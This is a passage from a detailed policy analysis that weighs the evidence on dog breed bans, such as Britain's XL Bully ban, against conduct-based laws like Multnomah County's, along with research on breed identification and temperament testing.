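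More than 70 municipalities in the US state of Missouri have banned or restricted certain breeds. Wyker and Gupta (2024), in *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities*, compared emergency visits for dog bites from 2010 to 2015 in places with and without such laws. After matching the two groups on population, housing and estimated dog ownership, they found no association between breed laws and bite visits. The share of young boys in the population seemed to matter more, with visits 13.8% higher for each extra percentage point of the population who were boys aged five to nine.

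Wyker and Gupta compared places over a single period, so they could not see whether bites fell when a law came in. A town may pass a ban because it has unusually many bites. If the ban then brought the town down to the average, the ban would appear to have done nothing. Matching places on housing and dog numbers reduces this problem only if those factors explain why the town had so many bites.

The Manitoba and Missouri results do not necessarily conflict, because the Manitoba study counted hospital admissions and the Missouri study counted emergency visits, which include many minor bites. If pit bulls bite no more often than other dogs but cause worse injuries, a ban could reduce admissions without much effect on visits. Admissions also fell in Catalonia, while the studies in Aragón and Odense, which found no effect, counted treated bites of every severity. Ireland does not fit this pattern,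 and with so few studies the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

### What has happened since the XL Bully ban

The most recent test of a breed ban comes from Britain. English hospitals recorded 10,787 admissions of people bitten or struck by a dog in 2024/25, the ban's first full year, compared with 6,097 in 2010/11, according to Tierwelt's *Hundebisse* (2026). The article covers the findings of the Responsible Dog Ownership taskforce, a group of police, council and animal welfare representatives that reported to the UK government in 2026.

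The taskforce compared this 77% rise with a 35% rise in the number of dogs in Britain, from 8.2 million in 2011 to 11.1 million in 2025. That would mean about 31% more admissions per dog. But population estimates vary widely. BMJ Group cites 13.6 million dogs for the UK in 2024, and if the population grew that much, admissions per dog have barely risen.

Health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament there were 10,678 admissions in 2023/24. The figures for the two years before that appear in Skeptic's *American Bully XL Attacks and the Campaign That Banned the Breed*, an article by the person who led the campaign for the ban. The article also counts deaths by the year of the attack. The offence counts in the table come from the BBC's *Dog attacks up nationwide over past five years*, which used figures from police forces in England and Wales.

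| Year | Hospital admissions in England (year from April) | Police-recorded offences of an out-of-control dog causing injury | Deaths in the UK, by year of attack | Deaths involving an American Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,819 | No comparable figure | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 9,342 | No comparable figure | 10 | 5 |
| 2023 | 10,678 | 31,398 | 9 | 5 |
| 2024 | 10,787 | 32,568 | 3 in part of the year | 2 in part of the year |

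Admissions rose by 14% in 2023/24 and by only 1% in 2024/25. The ban may have helped slow the rise, but the earlier increase was unusually large and one year of data is weak evidence.

Newswav's *Fatal dog bites soar by more than 200 per cent* reports that RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, counted 12,423 hospital admissions in 2023/24. That is 16% above Smyth's figure, probably because RoSPA included other parts of the UK. Both figures are far below the number of people bitten by dogs, since most bites do not lead to admission.

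It is unclear whether police-recorded offences rose or fell in 2025, because nobody has published a consistent series for the same forces. Elliott's *Britain's dog attack crisis* reports that attacks kept rising, and gives 29,400 offences in 2025, up from 16,040 in 2020, using figures that the Daily Mirror obtained. That 2025 total is 10% lower than the BBC's 32,568 for 2024, most likely because fewer forces supplied figures to the Mirror than to the BBC. Totals differ even for the same year, with RoSPA giving 31,920 for 2024.

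The counts of deaths conflict for a different reason. RoSPA reported six deaths in 2022 and 20 in 2023, while Skeptic lists ten and nine. The Office for National Statistics counts deaths in England and Wales by the year they are registered, which can be long after the attack if there is an inquest. RoSPA probably used these figures. If so, many of the 20 people listed under 2023 had died in 2022 or earlier, and fatal attacks did not triple within a year.

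Late registration may not explain the whole difference, since the two-year totals also differ (26 and 19), although some of the extra deaths could date from before 2022. The official category also includes people struck by a dog, for example in a fall, and a list of fatal attacks could leave them out.

The record of deaths by year of attack is patchy since the ban. Skeptic reports that XL Bullies killed two people in the first part of 2024, and the BBC reported further deaths in Bristol and Cheshire in 2025. In April 2026, dogs killed a three-month-old girl, a 19-year-old woman and a woman in her 70s, but Elliott does not give the breed in any of these cases.

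### Why deaths could fall while bites do not

The strongest evidence for the ban is that American Bullies were involved in 12 of the 23 fatal attacks that Skeptic lists from 2021 to 2023. From 2001 to 2021, dogs killed an average of 3.3 people a year, and never more than six. They killed ten in 2022 and nine in 2023, a rise that chance alone is very unlikely to explain. Without the attacks by American Bullies, those totals would have been five and four, within the earlier range.

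Skeptic's article accuses animal charities of obscuring this by focusing on the number of bites, which gives a nip from a chihuahua the same weight as an attack that tears off someone's arm. This is a fair objection to using total bites to judge a ban meant to prevent deaths. The Spanish and Danish studies cannot show whether a ban saves lives, because deaths are so rare that a regional study would include hardly any.

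Rough arithmetic suggests that removing a breed could cut deaths substantially while barely changing hospital admissions. The 57,000 or so registered XL Bullies were about 0.5% of Britain's dogs. If each was five times as likely as another dog to put someone in hospital, replacing them all with ordinary dogs would cut admissions by about 2%, or roughly 200 a year in England. Admissions rose by more than 1,300 in 2023/24, so a reduction of 200 would be almost impossible to detect. If the same dogs cause half of all deaths, replacing them could nearly halve deaths.

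Any such benefit would take time to appear, because registered XL Bullies remain in their owners' homes, where the muzzle rule does not apply. One of the two people killed by XL Bullies in early 2024 had raised the dogs from puppies, and the other was looking after her son's dogs. The ban on breeding should eventually prevent deaths like these, but only as the existing dogs die over the next decade or so.

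The benefit would also be hard to prove. Even if the ban halved yearly deaths from ten to five, the difference between the two years before it and the two years after would not be statistically significant by the usual standard, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. A significant result would need about three years of data on each side, but deaths were high for only two years before the ban.

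Even a clear fall in deaths might not be due to the ban, since the campaign and the news coverage may have made people warier of large dogs. Buyers could also switch to other types of dog, which would offset some of the ban's benefit. Vet Times (2026) mentions newspaper allegations that breeders were already promoting smaller dogs that were just as powerful but legal to sell.

### The critics' case

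Opponents of breed bans argue that more than three decades is long enough to judge whether the Dangerous Dogs Act works. In 2018 a House of Commons committee found insufficient evidence for the government's claim that the breed ban was essential to public safety. UK Parliament's *Changing the dog breed ban is desirable, achievable* (2018), which presents the committee's findings, notes that attacks and yearly deaths had kept rising since the ban began and that hospital admissions had risen 81% since 2005.

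The RSPCA, the largest animal welfare charity in England and Wales, similarly argues through its dog welfare specialist, Samantha Gaines, that breed is a poor predictor of aggression and that the law is still failing to reduce incidents after 35 years (quoted in MRCVSonline). Lisa Sparkes, a criminology lecturer at Bangor University, reached a similar view in a 2026 paper on the Act. *Targeting XL Bully won’t solve dog aggression, new study warns* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that Sparkes wants the law to focus on irresponsible ownership, training and socialisation instead.

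The rise in admissions shows that the Act has not solved the problem of dog bites, but the breed ban may still have had an effect, because there might have been even more admissions without it. The Act also contains a behaviour trigger, so if the rise is evidence against the breed ban, it is equally evidence against the trigger.

The long-term figures do support the critics in another way. England's hospital admission rate rose from 4.76 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 18.7 in 2023, according to BMJ Group. Much of that rise came before XL Bullies were common in Britain, and the arithmetic above suggests that they accounted for few admissions even at their peak. Other dogs therefore account for most of the increase, and a government that wanted to reduce injuries in general would have to address them too.

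Supporters and critics are therefore partly arguing about different goals. The ban could be a sensible way to prevent a few of the worst attacks each year and still do almost nothing for the ten thousand or so people who go into hospital. But official records can't show whether it prevents even the worst attacks, because they don't include which dogs were responsible.

### The missing breed records

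None of Britain's main official sources reliably links injuries or deaths to a type of dog. The ONS says it has no data on breed because death certificates seldom mention it. The police figures the BBC collected do not separate offences by breed or severity of injury. *Call to action following increase in dog attacks* (Webb, 2024) reports that Welsh hospital admissions rose by almost 55% over eight years, but hospital records do not include breed either, so nobody can work out how much XL Bullies contributed to the rise.

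This leaves the supporters' count of deaths without an official check, and some of its breed labels may be wrong. Relabelling a few of the 12 deaths would weaken the case for the ban considerably. The critics also cannot show that XL Bullies injure people no more often than other large dogs, because that too would require knowing which breeds caused the injuries.

Records that do mention the type can also be misleading. Northamptonshire Police searched two of its systems for reports involving an "XL bully" and found 30 from 2023, 78 from 2024 and two from part of 2025. Many of the 2024 reports were probably about the ban itself, such as neighbours reporting an unmuzzled dog. That is more likely than attacks soaring in the first year of the ban and then almost stopping. A new law changes what people report and what the police write down, so even a count by breed can rise without any increase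 in attacks.

The Animal Sentience Committee (2025), which advises the UK government on whether its policies take account of animal welfare, found that everyone it consulted agreed there is a critical lack of accurate data on dog bites. Nobody has to report a bite, and existing records often leave out what led up to it. The committee concluded that ministers had added the XL Bully to the banned list without a sound evidence base, and described an "evidence void" underlying the law.

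The committee supported investigating serious incidents much like an inquest. Investigators would grade each bite on a standard severity scale and record the dog's history and what set off the attack. They would also measure the dog and take its DNA, which police often fail to do even when they have killed it at the scene. Researchers could then compare serious attacks by XL Bullies with those by other large dogs as the banned dogs die out.

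In 2021 a study for the UK government recommended a trial of standardised records, and the Responsible Dog Ownership taskforce was set up to consider the study's recommendations. The taskforce, whose remit excluded breed-specific law, now wants a legal duty to record incidents and has made consistent data one of its four priorities. In March 2026 the government promised only to consider the taskforce's recommendations.

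## Did laws aimed at dogs' behaviour reduce harm?

There is some evidence that laws responding to a dog's conduct reduce harm, but less than their supporters suggest. The best result comes from Multnomah County in Oregon, which includes Portland. Far fewer dogs there caused a second incident after the county began restricting dogs that had bitten or threatened someone. Much of the other evidence campaigners cite concerns licensing and lead rules, which apply to every dog. Scotland has had a conduct law since 2011, but councils have used it so little that its record is weak evidence about such laws in general.

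### How the Multnomah law works

In 1986 a pit bull killed a five-year-old boy who had wandered into a fenced backyard, according to Willamette Week's *Dead Dog Walking*. Multnomah County responded with a five-step scale that does not depend on breed. The current version is in *Chapter 13*, its animal code.

| Class | What the dog did | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Menaced or chased someone while loose | Fence or tether the dog whenever it is outside and off the lead |
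| Level 2 | Injured a domestic animal while loose | Keep it in a secure enclosure whenever it is off the lead |
| Level 3 | Bit someone aggressively while confined or on a lead | As for level 2, with warning signs at home and a muzzle and lead elsewhere |
| Level 4 | Bit someone aggressively or killed a domestic animal while loose, or repeated level 3 behaviour | As for level 3 |
| Dangerous | Seriously injured or killed someone, or served as a weapon in a crime | Have it put down or keep it in a high-security enclosure, as the county decides |

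A case usually starts with a report. Officers investigate, and witnesses who saw the behaviour sign statements. The director of animal services chooses the dog's class, but can exempt a dog if the victim was tormenting it or trespassing. The owner receives a written notice of the restrictions and any fine, and can appeal to a hearings officer. The restrictions apply during the appeal. Owners pay for a microchip and a photograph so that officers can tell if the same dog offends again. If there is no further trouble, most restrictions can end after one year for the two lowest classes and after two years for the next two.

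If the county does not prove that an owner allowed the behaviour, it can still restrict the dog, but the owner pays no fine. Section 3 of Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act, by contrast, creates a criminal offence, so prosecutors have to prove a case against a person.

### Repeat incidents in Multnomah County

Mike Oswald, who ran the county's animal control service, published an evaluation in 1991. Repeat incidents involving the same dog had fallen from 25% to 7%, according to the Animals and Society Institute's *Dog Bites* (2014), a paper arguing against breed bans.

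That is a large fall, and repeat incidents are a sensible measure for a rule that mostly applies after a first incident. But Oswald both directed and evaluated the programme, and compared the county only with its own past. The rate may also have dropped because the mix of dogs in the records changed. If the new law encouraged people to report milder behaviour, such as a loose dog chasing a jogger, it would have added more dogs that were never likely to offend again.

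Even at face value, the result implies a much smaller fall in total incidents than in repeat incidents. If 100 dogs each cause a first incident and 25 of them cause a second, the total is 125. If only seven cause a second, the total is 107, or 14% lower.

The Animals and Society Institute also reports that bites recorded in the county fell by about 25% between 2004 and 2011, and calls about bites and loose aggressive dogs fell by about 39%. The programme was already 18 years old in 2004, so it is unclear why it would have started reducing bites then. Reconstructive surgery for dog bites fell by 35% across the United States between 2000 and 2012, according to the same paper, so the county may have followed a national trend.

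Multnomah County Animal Services' *Dangerous and Potentially Dangerous Dogs* calls the programme "very successful" because most classified dogs have no further incidents. But on Oswald's figures, that was probably true of most offending dogs before the programme began.

Gail O'Connell Babcock, who led local opposition to the law, argued in Animal People's *Bad dogs or bad dog laws?* (1995) that it did not accurately identify the dogs that were real hazards, and that it let one agency act as "police, prosecutor, and judge". Her first complaint is strongest at level 1, where a dog can be classified for only threatening someone. The Animals and Society Institute cites research in which 41% of dogs had growled, snarled or snapped at a person they knew. Only 15% had ever bitten, and fewer than one in ten of those bites caused an injury. A rule that covered every dog that threatens people would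 therefore restrict many harmless dogs. Multnomah limits this problem by applying level 1 only to loose dogs and requiring little of their owners. In 2013–14 the county classified 256 dogs as potentially dangerous and four as dangerous, according to Willamette Week.

### How many attacks come from dogs with a record

An incident trigger cannot prevent a dog's first attack, so its value depends on how many serious attacks come from dogs the authorities already know about. Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure. Oswald's 25% gives a rough idea for incidents of all kinds. In the example above, 25 of the 125 incidents, or one in five, came from a dog with a record. The share for serious attacks could be higher or lower.

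The most detailed American research on dog-bite deaths mainly concerns how people kept and supervised their dogs. *Co-occurrence of potentially preventable factors in 256 dog bite–related fatalities* (Patronek, 2013) examined deaths between 2000 and 2009, and the National Canine Research Council's *Dog Bite-Related Fatalities in the United States, 2000-2015* (2015) continued the work. A history of poor care may well make an attack more likely, but a conduct law does not apply unless somebody reports what the dog did.

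Many people don't report dog attacks to the police. The Scottish Parliament's *Post-legislative Scrutiny* includes evidence from Judy Evans, a plastic surgeon, who said that relatives of bitten children had often not wanted the police involved because the dog was the family's own. Doctors had to respect their wishes. A dog's first recorded attack may therefore be its second or third.

A law aimed at dogs' behaviour can restrict a dog before its first bite if the law covers threats as well as bites, as Multnomah County's does at level 1. But such a law also restricts a larger number of harmless dogs.

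### Scotland's dog control notices

Evans was speaking to a committee reviewing the Control of Dogs (Scotland) Act 2010. The Act lets a council serve a dog control notice on an owner who does not keep a dog under control effectively and consistently, if the dog's behaviour has given someone reasonable cause for alarm, even without an attack.

A dog control notice can require a muzzle and a lead in public, and breaching one is a crime, according to the Scottish Government's *Dog Control Notices*. The Scottish Parliament's *Control of Dogs (Scotland) Act 2010* also gives owners a right of appeal and requires councils to monitor whether notices work. The procedure is fairly demanding, since two of its three main stages need evidence from at least two sources, according to the Scottish Government's guidance for councils, also titled *Control of Dogs (Scotland) Act 2010*.

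Councils served 92 notices in 2011/12 and 339 in 2017/18. Use varied widely between councils. By the time of the review, Renfrewshire had served 110 notices since the Act took effect, while neighbouring East Renfrewshire had served two and Glasgow three. The total later fell to 212 in 2022 and was 227 in the first eleven months of 2023, according to the Scottish Government's *Dog Control Notices and Voluntary Dog Control Notices Statistics*.

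The committee concluded in 2019 that the Act had had limited effect and that attacks had not fallen, but said that poor data prevented it from measuring the effect accurately. The evidence it heard was mixed. In Greater Glasgow and Clyde, emergency visits for dog bites fell from an average of 2,005 a year from 2014 to 2016 to 1,417 in 2018, but in two nearby health areas they were at a four-year high. The committee expected a successful Act to reduce prosecutions under the Dangerous Dogs Act, but these barely changed, from 86 in 2010/11 to 82 in 2017/18. However, prosecutions depend on how hard the police pursue cases as well as on how dogs behave.

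There were also too few notices to expect much effect. An emergency doctor told the committee that Scottish hospitals treat about 5,000 people a year for dog attacks. If every notice served in 2017/18 had prevented one of those attacks, the total would have fallen by about 7%.

The committee also found that some police officers and councils did not understand their duties under the Act. Councils could ask a court to order a dog's destruction but had no power to seize it while they waited. Ministers had been able to set up a national database of notices since 2011, but it did not open until February 2022. When asked how many breaches had led to a conviction, the Scottish Government said it did not have the information.

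Another difficulty for Scottish prosecutors is that section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act requires them to prove "reasonable apprehension" that the dog would bite. The committee reported that this had led people to believe in a "one free bite" rule. In England, an owner who had no reason to expect the bite can still be guilty.

### Rules that apply to every dog

General duties, such as licensing a dog or keeping it on a lead, apply to every dog, whatever its behaviour. They are therefore closer to rules based on category, with all dogs as the category. Supporters of "deed not breed" still often count them as part of their approach. National Canine Research Council's *Effective policies*, for instance, recommends leads, fines and owner education together. The AI equivalent of a general duty would be requiring every model to be registered, whatever its size or test results.

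The broadest review of the evidence, *Systematic review of dog bite prevention strategies* (Duncan-Sutherland, Lissaman and colleagues, 2022), found 43 studies of ways to prevent bites or aggression, 15 of which dealt with dog-control law. It concluded that such laws can reduce bites and that breed-specific ones had less effect. The laws it credits include lead rules and the control of strays. PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, adds registration, owner licensing, sterilisation, and penalties for attacks and roaming to the list. Only the penalties depend on what a particular dog has done. The review is therefore mainly evidence for general duties, and it recommends tighter restrictions on all dogs.

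The evidence is also fairly weak. *Incidence, Prevalence, and Risk Factors of Dog Bites in Pediatric Populations*, a plan for a new review, notes that earlier reviews of dog legislation had small samples, combined very different studies and could not establish cause and effect. Duncan-Sutherland also surveyed New Zealand councils about their dog control and compared the answers with injury claims, but found no clear link.

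Enforcement may matter more than which duties the law imposes. Clarke and Fraser (2013), in *Animal control measures and their relationship to the reported incidence*, compared 36 Canadian municipalities, where reported bites ranged from none to 9 per 10,000 people a year, with a median of 1.9. Municipalities that issued more fines to dog owners for breaking local rules generally had more reported bites. Clarke's thesis, *A survey of urban Canadian animal control practices*, attributes this to people being more likely to report a bite where officers are active. But the municipalities that issued the most fines had far fewer reported bites than this trend would predict. A curve that rises and then bends downwards accounted for 52% of the variation between municipalities.

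Clarke and Fraser infer that very active ticketing prevents bites. This is plausible, but the bend in the curve depends on the municipalities that ticketed most actively, which may differ from the rest in other ways. The comparison also cannot show whether bites fell in any one municipality when it increased ticketing.

Calgary has an international reputation for reducing dog bites without breed rules. Its Responsible Pet Ownership Bylaw dates from 2006. RSPCA's *Taking the lead* calls the city's approach "very effective" and reports that bites to people and animals there fell between 2012 and 2022. However, in City of Calgary's *Dog owners reminded that with ownership comes responsibility* (2013), officials said reported bites had risen over the previous four years, and attributed the increase to better reporting. The RSPCA's comparison is therefore less convincing, because it starts towards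 the end of a rise, which makes the later fall look bigger.

Calgary's population grew over the decade and dog ownership increased around the pandemic, so population trends do not explain the fall. The city's replacement bylaw does not explain it either, because it took full effect only in January 2022, according to ACLRC's *Calgary's Responsible Pet Ownership Bylaw*. But the RSPCA did not compare Calgary with another city, and reporting habits could have changed again.

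If Calgary's bylaw did help, it is hard to say which part was responsible. Every dog needs a licence, and the RSPCA says that up to 90% have had one in recent years. Fees bring in about C$5.7 million a year, which pays for animal services and part of enforcement. Calgary also has conduct rules, under which a dog that repeatedly threatens people can be classed as a nuisance. It must then wear a muzzle in public, obey a night-time curfew and attend sessions with a trainer. Researchers writing for the University of Calgary (2021) emphasised the licensing and worried that a revised bylaw focused too much on stricter enforcement.

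### Comparing conduct laws with breed bans

No published study appears to have compared, over time, places that adopted a conduct law with places that adopted a breed ban. Calgary has never had breed rules, so a before-and-after comparison of the two approaches isn't possible there.

Clarke and Fraser come closest to a direct comparison, because they looked at ticketing and breed rules in the same municipalities. Reported bites were no lower in places with breed rules, whereas very active ticketing seemed to help. But the comparison is uneven, because they measured how actively each place issued tickets but only whether it had a breed law, so an unenforced ban counted the same as a strictly enforced one.

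The Manitoba study happens to compare a breed ban with a breed-neutral law, because Brandon adopted its breed-neutral law four years after Winnipeg banned pit bulls. Hospital admissions fell in Winnipeg relative to Brandon, which slightly favours the ban.

Britain has had both a breed ban and a conduct offence since 1991, so its long rise in dog-related hospital admissions counts against both as enforced there. The RSPCA says that police and councils are critically short of money to enforce them. Better funding might well make the conduct offence more effective, but it could do the same for the breed ban.

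## How accurately breeds are identified and bites predicted

Both kinds of dog law depend on judging dogs correctly. Under a breed ban, officials have to recognise the banned dogs, and the ban makes sense only if those dogs are more dangerous than others. But people are poor at recognising pit bulls among mixed-breed dogs, and breed is a weak predictor of how an individual dog behaves. A temperament test has to predict what a dog will do at home or in the street. Such tests are not clearly better, because serious biters are so rare that most dogs that fail would probably never have hurt anyone badly.

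### Recognising a pit bull

*Inconsistent identification of pit bull-type dogs by shelter staff* (Olson, Levy and colleagues, 2015) compared the breeds named by animal shelter staff with DNA test results. At each of four shelters, four staff members judged the same 30 dogs, making 16 staff and 120 dogs in total.

The DNA tests identified 25 dogs as pit bull types, but at least one staff member gave that label to 62 dogs. Individual assessors recognised between 33% and 75% of the pit bull types they saw, and correctly ruled out between 52% and 100% of the other dogs. Five of the 25 were not recognised by any assessor. A poster of early results by Olson, Levy and Norby gives examples of both kinds of mistake. All four assessors thought one dog was part pit bull type, but its DNA test indicated Irish water spaniel, Siberian husky and Boston terrier. Another dog was a quarter American Staffordshire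 terrier, a close relative of the pit bull, but the staff's guesses included a Jack Russell cross and a chihuahua cross.

The assessors also disagreed with each other. A typical pair gave the same answer for about 80% of dogs, but two people will often agree by chance when most dogs are not pit bulls. Kappa, which corrects for this, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

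The National Canine Research Council, which opposes breed laws, exaggerates when it describes the staff's accuracy as worse than a coin toss. The average assessor missed half of the pit bull types, as a coin toss would, but a coin toss would also mislabel half of the other dogs, and every assessor did at least slightly better than that.

Voith, Trevejo and colleagues (2013) found similar problems in *Comparison of Visual and DNA Breed Identification of Dogs and Inter-Observer Reliability*. They showed one-minute videos of 20 dogs to 923 people, most of whom had worked in animal control, shelters or veterinary medicine. For 14 of the dogs, fewer than half the viewers named a breed that the DNA test found. About 52% thought one dog was mainly pit bull or American Staffordshire terrier, although the test found neither. Viewers most often guessed that another dog was a Labrador, but the test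 detected no Labrador ancestry and found that the dog was a quarter American Staffordshire terrier.

All 20 of those dogs were mixed breeds, which are the hardest to identify. In *A canine identity crisis*, Gunter and colleagues (2018) report somewhat better results from a much larger group of shelter dogs. Staff recognised 67% of the 114 dogs with at least a quarter pit bull-type ancestry. Across all the dogs tested, staff correctly named the main breed for 57% and both of the top two breeds for only 10%.

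These errors can also get into the records that researchers use to compare breeds. *Dog bite injuries to humans and the use of breed-specific legislation* (Creedon and Ó Súilleabháin, 2017) surveyed 17 dog control officers in Ireland, which restricts certain breeds. Sixteen recorded breeds, and all of them identified dogs by eye, though most also asked the owner.

### The limits of DNA tests

Treating DNA results as correct probably makes the human assessors look a little less accurate than they are. The test Voith and colleagues used averaged 84% accuracy for first-generation crosses between two pure breeds, and it did not report breeds that made up less than an eighth of a dog's ancestry. In Olson's poster, a dog counted as a pit bull type only if the test found enough American Staffordshire terrier or Staffordshire bull terrier ancestry. A dog descended from American pit bull terriers,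 which many kennel clubs do not recognise as a breed, might not have been counted.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Two Commercial DNA-Based Breed Identification Tests for Pit Bull-Type Dogs*, sent samples from 21 dogs in Taiwan to two companies, Embark and Orivet. Both returned a result for 16 dogs, and they named the same main breed for eight. Both companies' results matched the pedigree for six purebred dogs, including a boxer and a Labrador. But the two companies and the owner named the same breed for only two of the seven pit bull types that the researchers could compare.

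The disagreements followed a pattern. Orivet did not report American pit bull terrier ancestry in any dog, and it described one dog as entirely American Staffordshire terrier that Embark had described as entirely American pit bull terrier. That difference would not affect the dog's legal status in Taiwan, which bans both breeds. Taiwan does not ban the American Bully, but Orivet does not have that breed in its database and tends to report these dogs as at least partly American Staffordshire terrier. Whether an American Bully is treated as legal could therefore depend on which company tested it.

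Danish police, working with the University of Copenhagen, used DNA tests on suspected banned dogs for years. Pihl (2026) reports in *I årevis er hunde blevet aflivet på baggrund af en test* that the test's manufacturer had warned against using it to decide whether to put dogs down. The police and the university stopped only when the manufacturer forbade it.

### Defining a type by appearance

British law avoids these problems by judging dogs on their appearance, regardless of breed name or DNA results. To decide whether a dog is an XL Bully, police and courts use the environment department's *Applying the XL Bully breed type conformation standard* (Defra, 2023). A male must be at least 51 cm tall at the shoulder and a female at least 48 cm. The dog must also have a "substantial number" of other features, such as a blocky head, a deep chest and a glossy coat.

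A dog can therefore belong to a banned type without having a banned breed in its family. The BBC's *Thousands of banned dogs living at home with owners* describes Lola, a cross between an American bulldog and a Staffordshire bull terrier, both of which are legal. Police measured her and classed her as a pit bull type. The campaign group Deed Not Breed says some puppies in a litter can be of a banned type while others are not. Neither outcome is a mistake under British law, so the studies that compare people's guesses with DNA do not show how often British police get a dog's type wrong.

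Anyone with a tape measure can check part of the answer, which is the main advantage of this approach. Yang and colleagues consider Britain's similar criteria for pit bulls more practical for officials than kennel-club standards because they include measurements and ratios. In Defra's first XL Bully standard, dated 31 October 2023, height was only one feature among many. Two weeks later the department made the minimum height compulsory, so the owner of a fully grown male that measures 48 cm can be confident that it is not an XL Bully.

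For taller dogs the answer still depends on judgement. The standard does not specify how many features are enough, and assessors must decide whether a neck is "heavy" or a tail is of "medium" length. Experts can disagree, as they did in *Henderson v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (High Court, 2018), where police officers had classed a stray called Olive as a pit bull type but an outside expert thought she had too few of the features.

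Doubts about a dog's type tend to count against the dog, because the owner has to show that it probably isn't a banned type. A stray like Olive may have nobody to argue for her, because the judges in *Henderson* held that wanting to adopt a dog does not give someone the right to dispute its type.

Between the end of 2023 and October 2024, West Midlands Police seized 449 dogs that they classed as XL Bullies and another 29 that they suspected but then cleared. Police therefore cleared about 6% of the suspected dogs, but this isn't an error rate, because the same force both suspected the dogs and judged them, and nobody knows how many XL Bullies it never noticed. Owners signed over 224 of the 449 to be put down, so a court probably never checked the type of many of those dogs. Even when police correct a mistake, owners can be without their dogs for days. BBC's *Owners shocked as dogs seized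 for XL bully checks* reports that an owner in Newport waited 12 days to get two dogs back.

When banned dogs are identified by appearance, there is also less reason to expect them to behave alike. If fighting dogs pass on aggression, they do so through their genes, and a dog can look like a pit bull without having those genes. John Tulloch, who studies dog bites at the University of Liverpool, told Vet Times that breeders can change a dog's build within a few generations.

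Behaviour plays a small part in deciding a dog's type under section 1, although summaries of the section often treat it as irrelevant. In *R v Knightsbridge Crown Court, ex parte Dunne; Brock v DPP* (1993), the High Court let courts use an American breed standard as a guide to what counts as a pit bull. Because that standard listed aggressiveness and biting ability among the breed's characteristics, the judges held that a dog's behaviour is relevant to its type but not conclusive, as *Dog 'type' not the same as 'breed'* (Magrath, 1993) explains. The XL Bully standard, by contrast, lists only physical features.

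### What breed reveals about behaviour

Even perfect identification would be of little use if the banned dogs behaved much like others. *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill, Hekman and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of this question, surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs about the animals' behaviour and analysed the DNA of 2,155. Breed explained only 9% of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs.

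Knowing a dog's breed makes a guess about its behaviour only slightly better than a guess based on the average dog. Breed seems to be even less informative about aggression. According to the National Canine Research Council's summary of the study, genetic differences accounted for almost none of the variation in how easily dogs are provoked.

Morrill and colleagues found that most of the behavioural traits they studied are partly inherited. *Natural Born Detourers* (2025), a study of how well different breeds learn by watching, says that many readers wrongly took their paper as proof that breeds inherit little or no distinctive behaviour. According to earlier research cited in *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding*, genes account for 68% of the differences between breeds in aggression towards strangers.

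Unlike the 9%, the 68% compares breed averages, and averaging cancels out most of the differences between individual dogs. Genes can explain why one breed is, on average, warier of strangers than another, but dogs within each breed vary so much that the average is little help in predicting how wary any one dog will be.

A small difference in average aggressiveness can also greatly change the number of extremely aggressive dogs. Suppose aggressiveness follows a bell curve, and only the most aggressive one in 1,000 ordinary dogs will attack someone seriously. If a breed's average is half a standard deviation higher, nearly five in 1,000 of its dogs will be at least that aggressive. If the breed makes up 1% of all dogs, membership of the breed explains only about 0.25% of the variation in aggressiveness, yet its dogs are almost five times as likely to attack someone seriously. Morrill's results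 can't show whether pit bulls differ this much, because the survey asked about everyday behaviour and only a very large sample would include many dogs that had seriously injured someone.

Supporters of breed laws can also reply that a large, strong dog does more damage when it bites, even if it is no more likely to bite than a spaniel. The Irish dog control officers made roughly this distinction. Only 19% thought that the restricted breeds were more aggressive than others, but 56% thought they could cause worse injuries than other dogs of similar size. These figures reflect opinions rather than measurements, but it is hard to dispute that larger dogs generally cause more severe injuries.

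In *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, Hogue, Howell and colleagues (2026) accept that the severity of a bite depends partly on the dog's size. They point out that hospital records therefore exaggerate how often large dogs bite, and want prevention to cover all bites.

The argument from severity supports a limit on size or strength better than it supports a list of breeds. The minimum height in the XL Bully definition is consistent with that argument, but the rest of the definition is not. A Rottweiler can be just as big and strong as an XL Bully, but Defra's *Coverage of XL Bully definition* (2023) explains that the ban does not apply to a dog that is clearly of another established breed, such as a Rottweiler.

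### Testing a dog's temperament

In 2000, the German state of Lower Saxony restricted a list of breeds but allowed exemptions for dogs that passed a standard temperament test. *Is breed-specific legislation justified?* (Schalke and colleagues, 2008) examined the results for 415 dogs from breeds including the Rottweiler and the bull terrier. About 95% showed no excessive or inappropriate aggression. *Is there a difference?* (Ott and colleagues, 2008) reported results of the same test for 70 golden retrievers, a breed with a gentle reputation. Only one reacted inappropriately.

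The difference between 5% and 1.4% was not statistically significant, but 70 golden retrievers are too few to show whether the listed breeds are more aggressive, though critics of breed laws often cite these studies as evidence that they are not. If golden retrievers failed at the same 5% rate as the listed dogs, a sample of 70 would contain one failure or none about one time in eight. The results are also compatible with the listed dogs being several times as likely to fail. Owners who needed an exemption also had a strong reason to train their dogs for the test, which could have hidden a difference.

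A more basic problem is that a dog may pass a test and still bite someone. Hogue and colleagues report that assessors in Britain typically might show the dog a child-sized doll, startle it with a noise, or take its food bowl away with an artificial hand, often in quick succession. The setting is usually controlled and very unlike the dog's home or the place where a bite happened.

British courts rely on such assessments when they decide whether a dog is safe to spare, yet they set no minimum standard for assessors, who need no training in judging risk. Two assessors may also use different tests on the same dog. Hogue and colleagues worry that after a widely reported killing, assessors may overestimate the danger from any dog that looks like the one responsible.

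Animal shelters have used behaviour tests for decades to decide which dogs to offer for adoption and which to put down. Hogue and colleagues report that these tests are very poor at predicting how a dog will behave in a new home. Even tests with some proven predictive ability can give different results in different places.

In *No Better than Flipping a Coin* (2016), Gary Patronek and Janis Bradley argue that a better behaviour test for shelter dogs would not help much. Serious aggression is uncommon among the dogs that shelters consider for adoption, so even a fairly accurate test will fail many harmless dogs for each dangerous one it finds.

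### Why most dogs that fail are harmless

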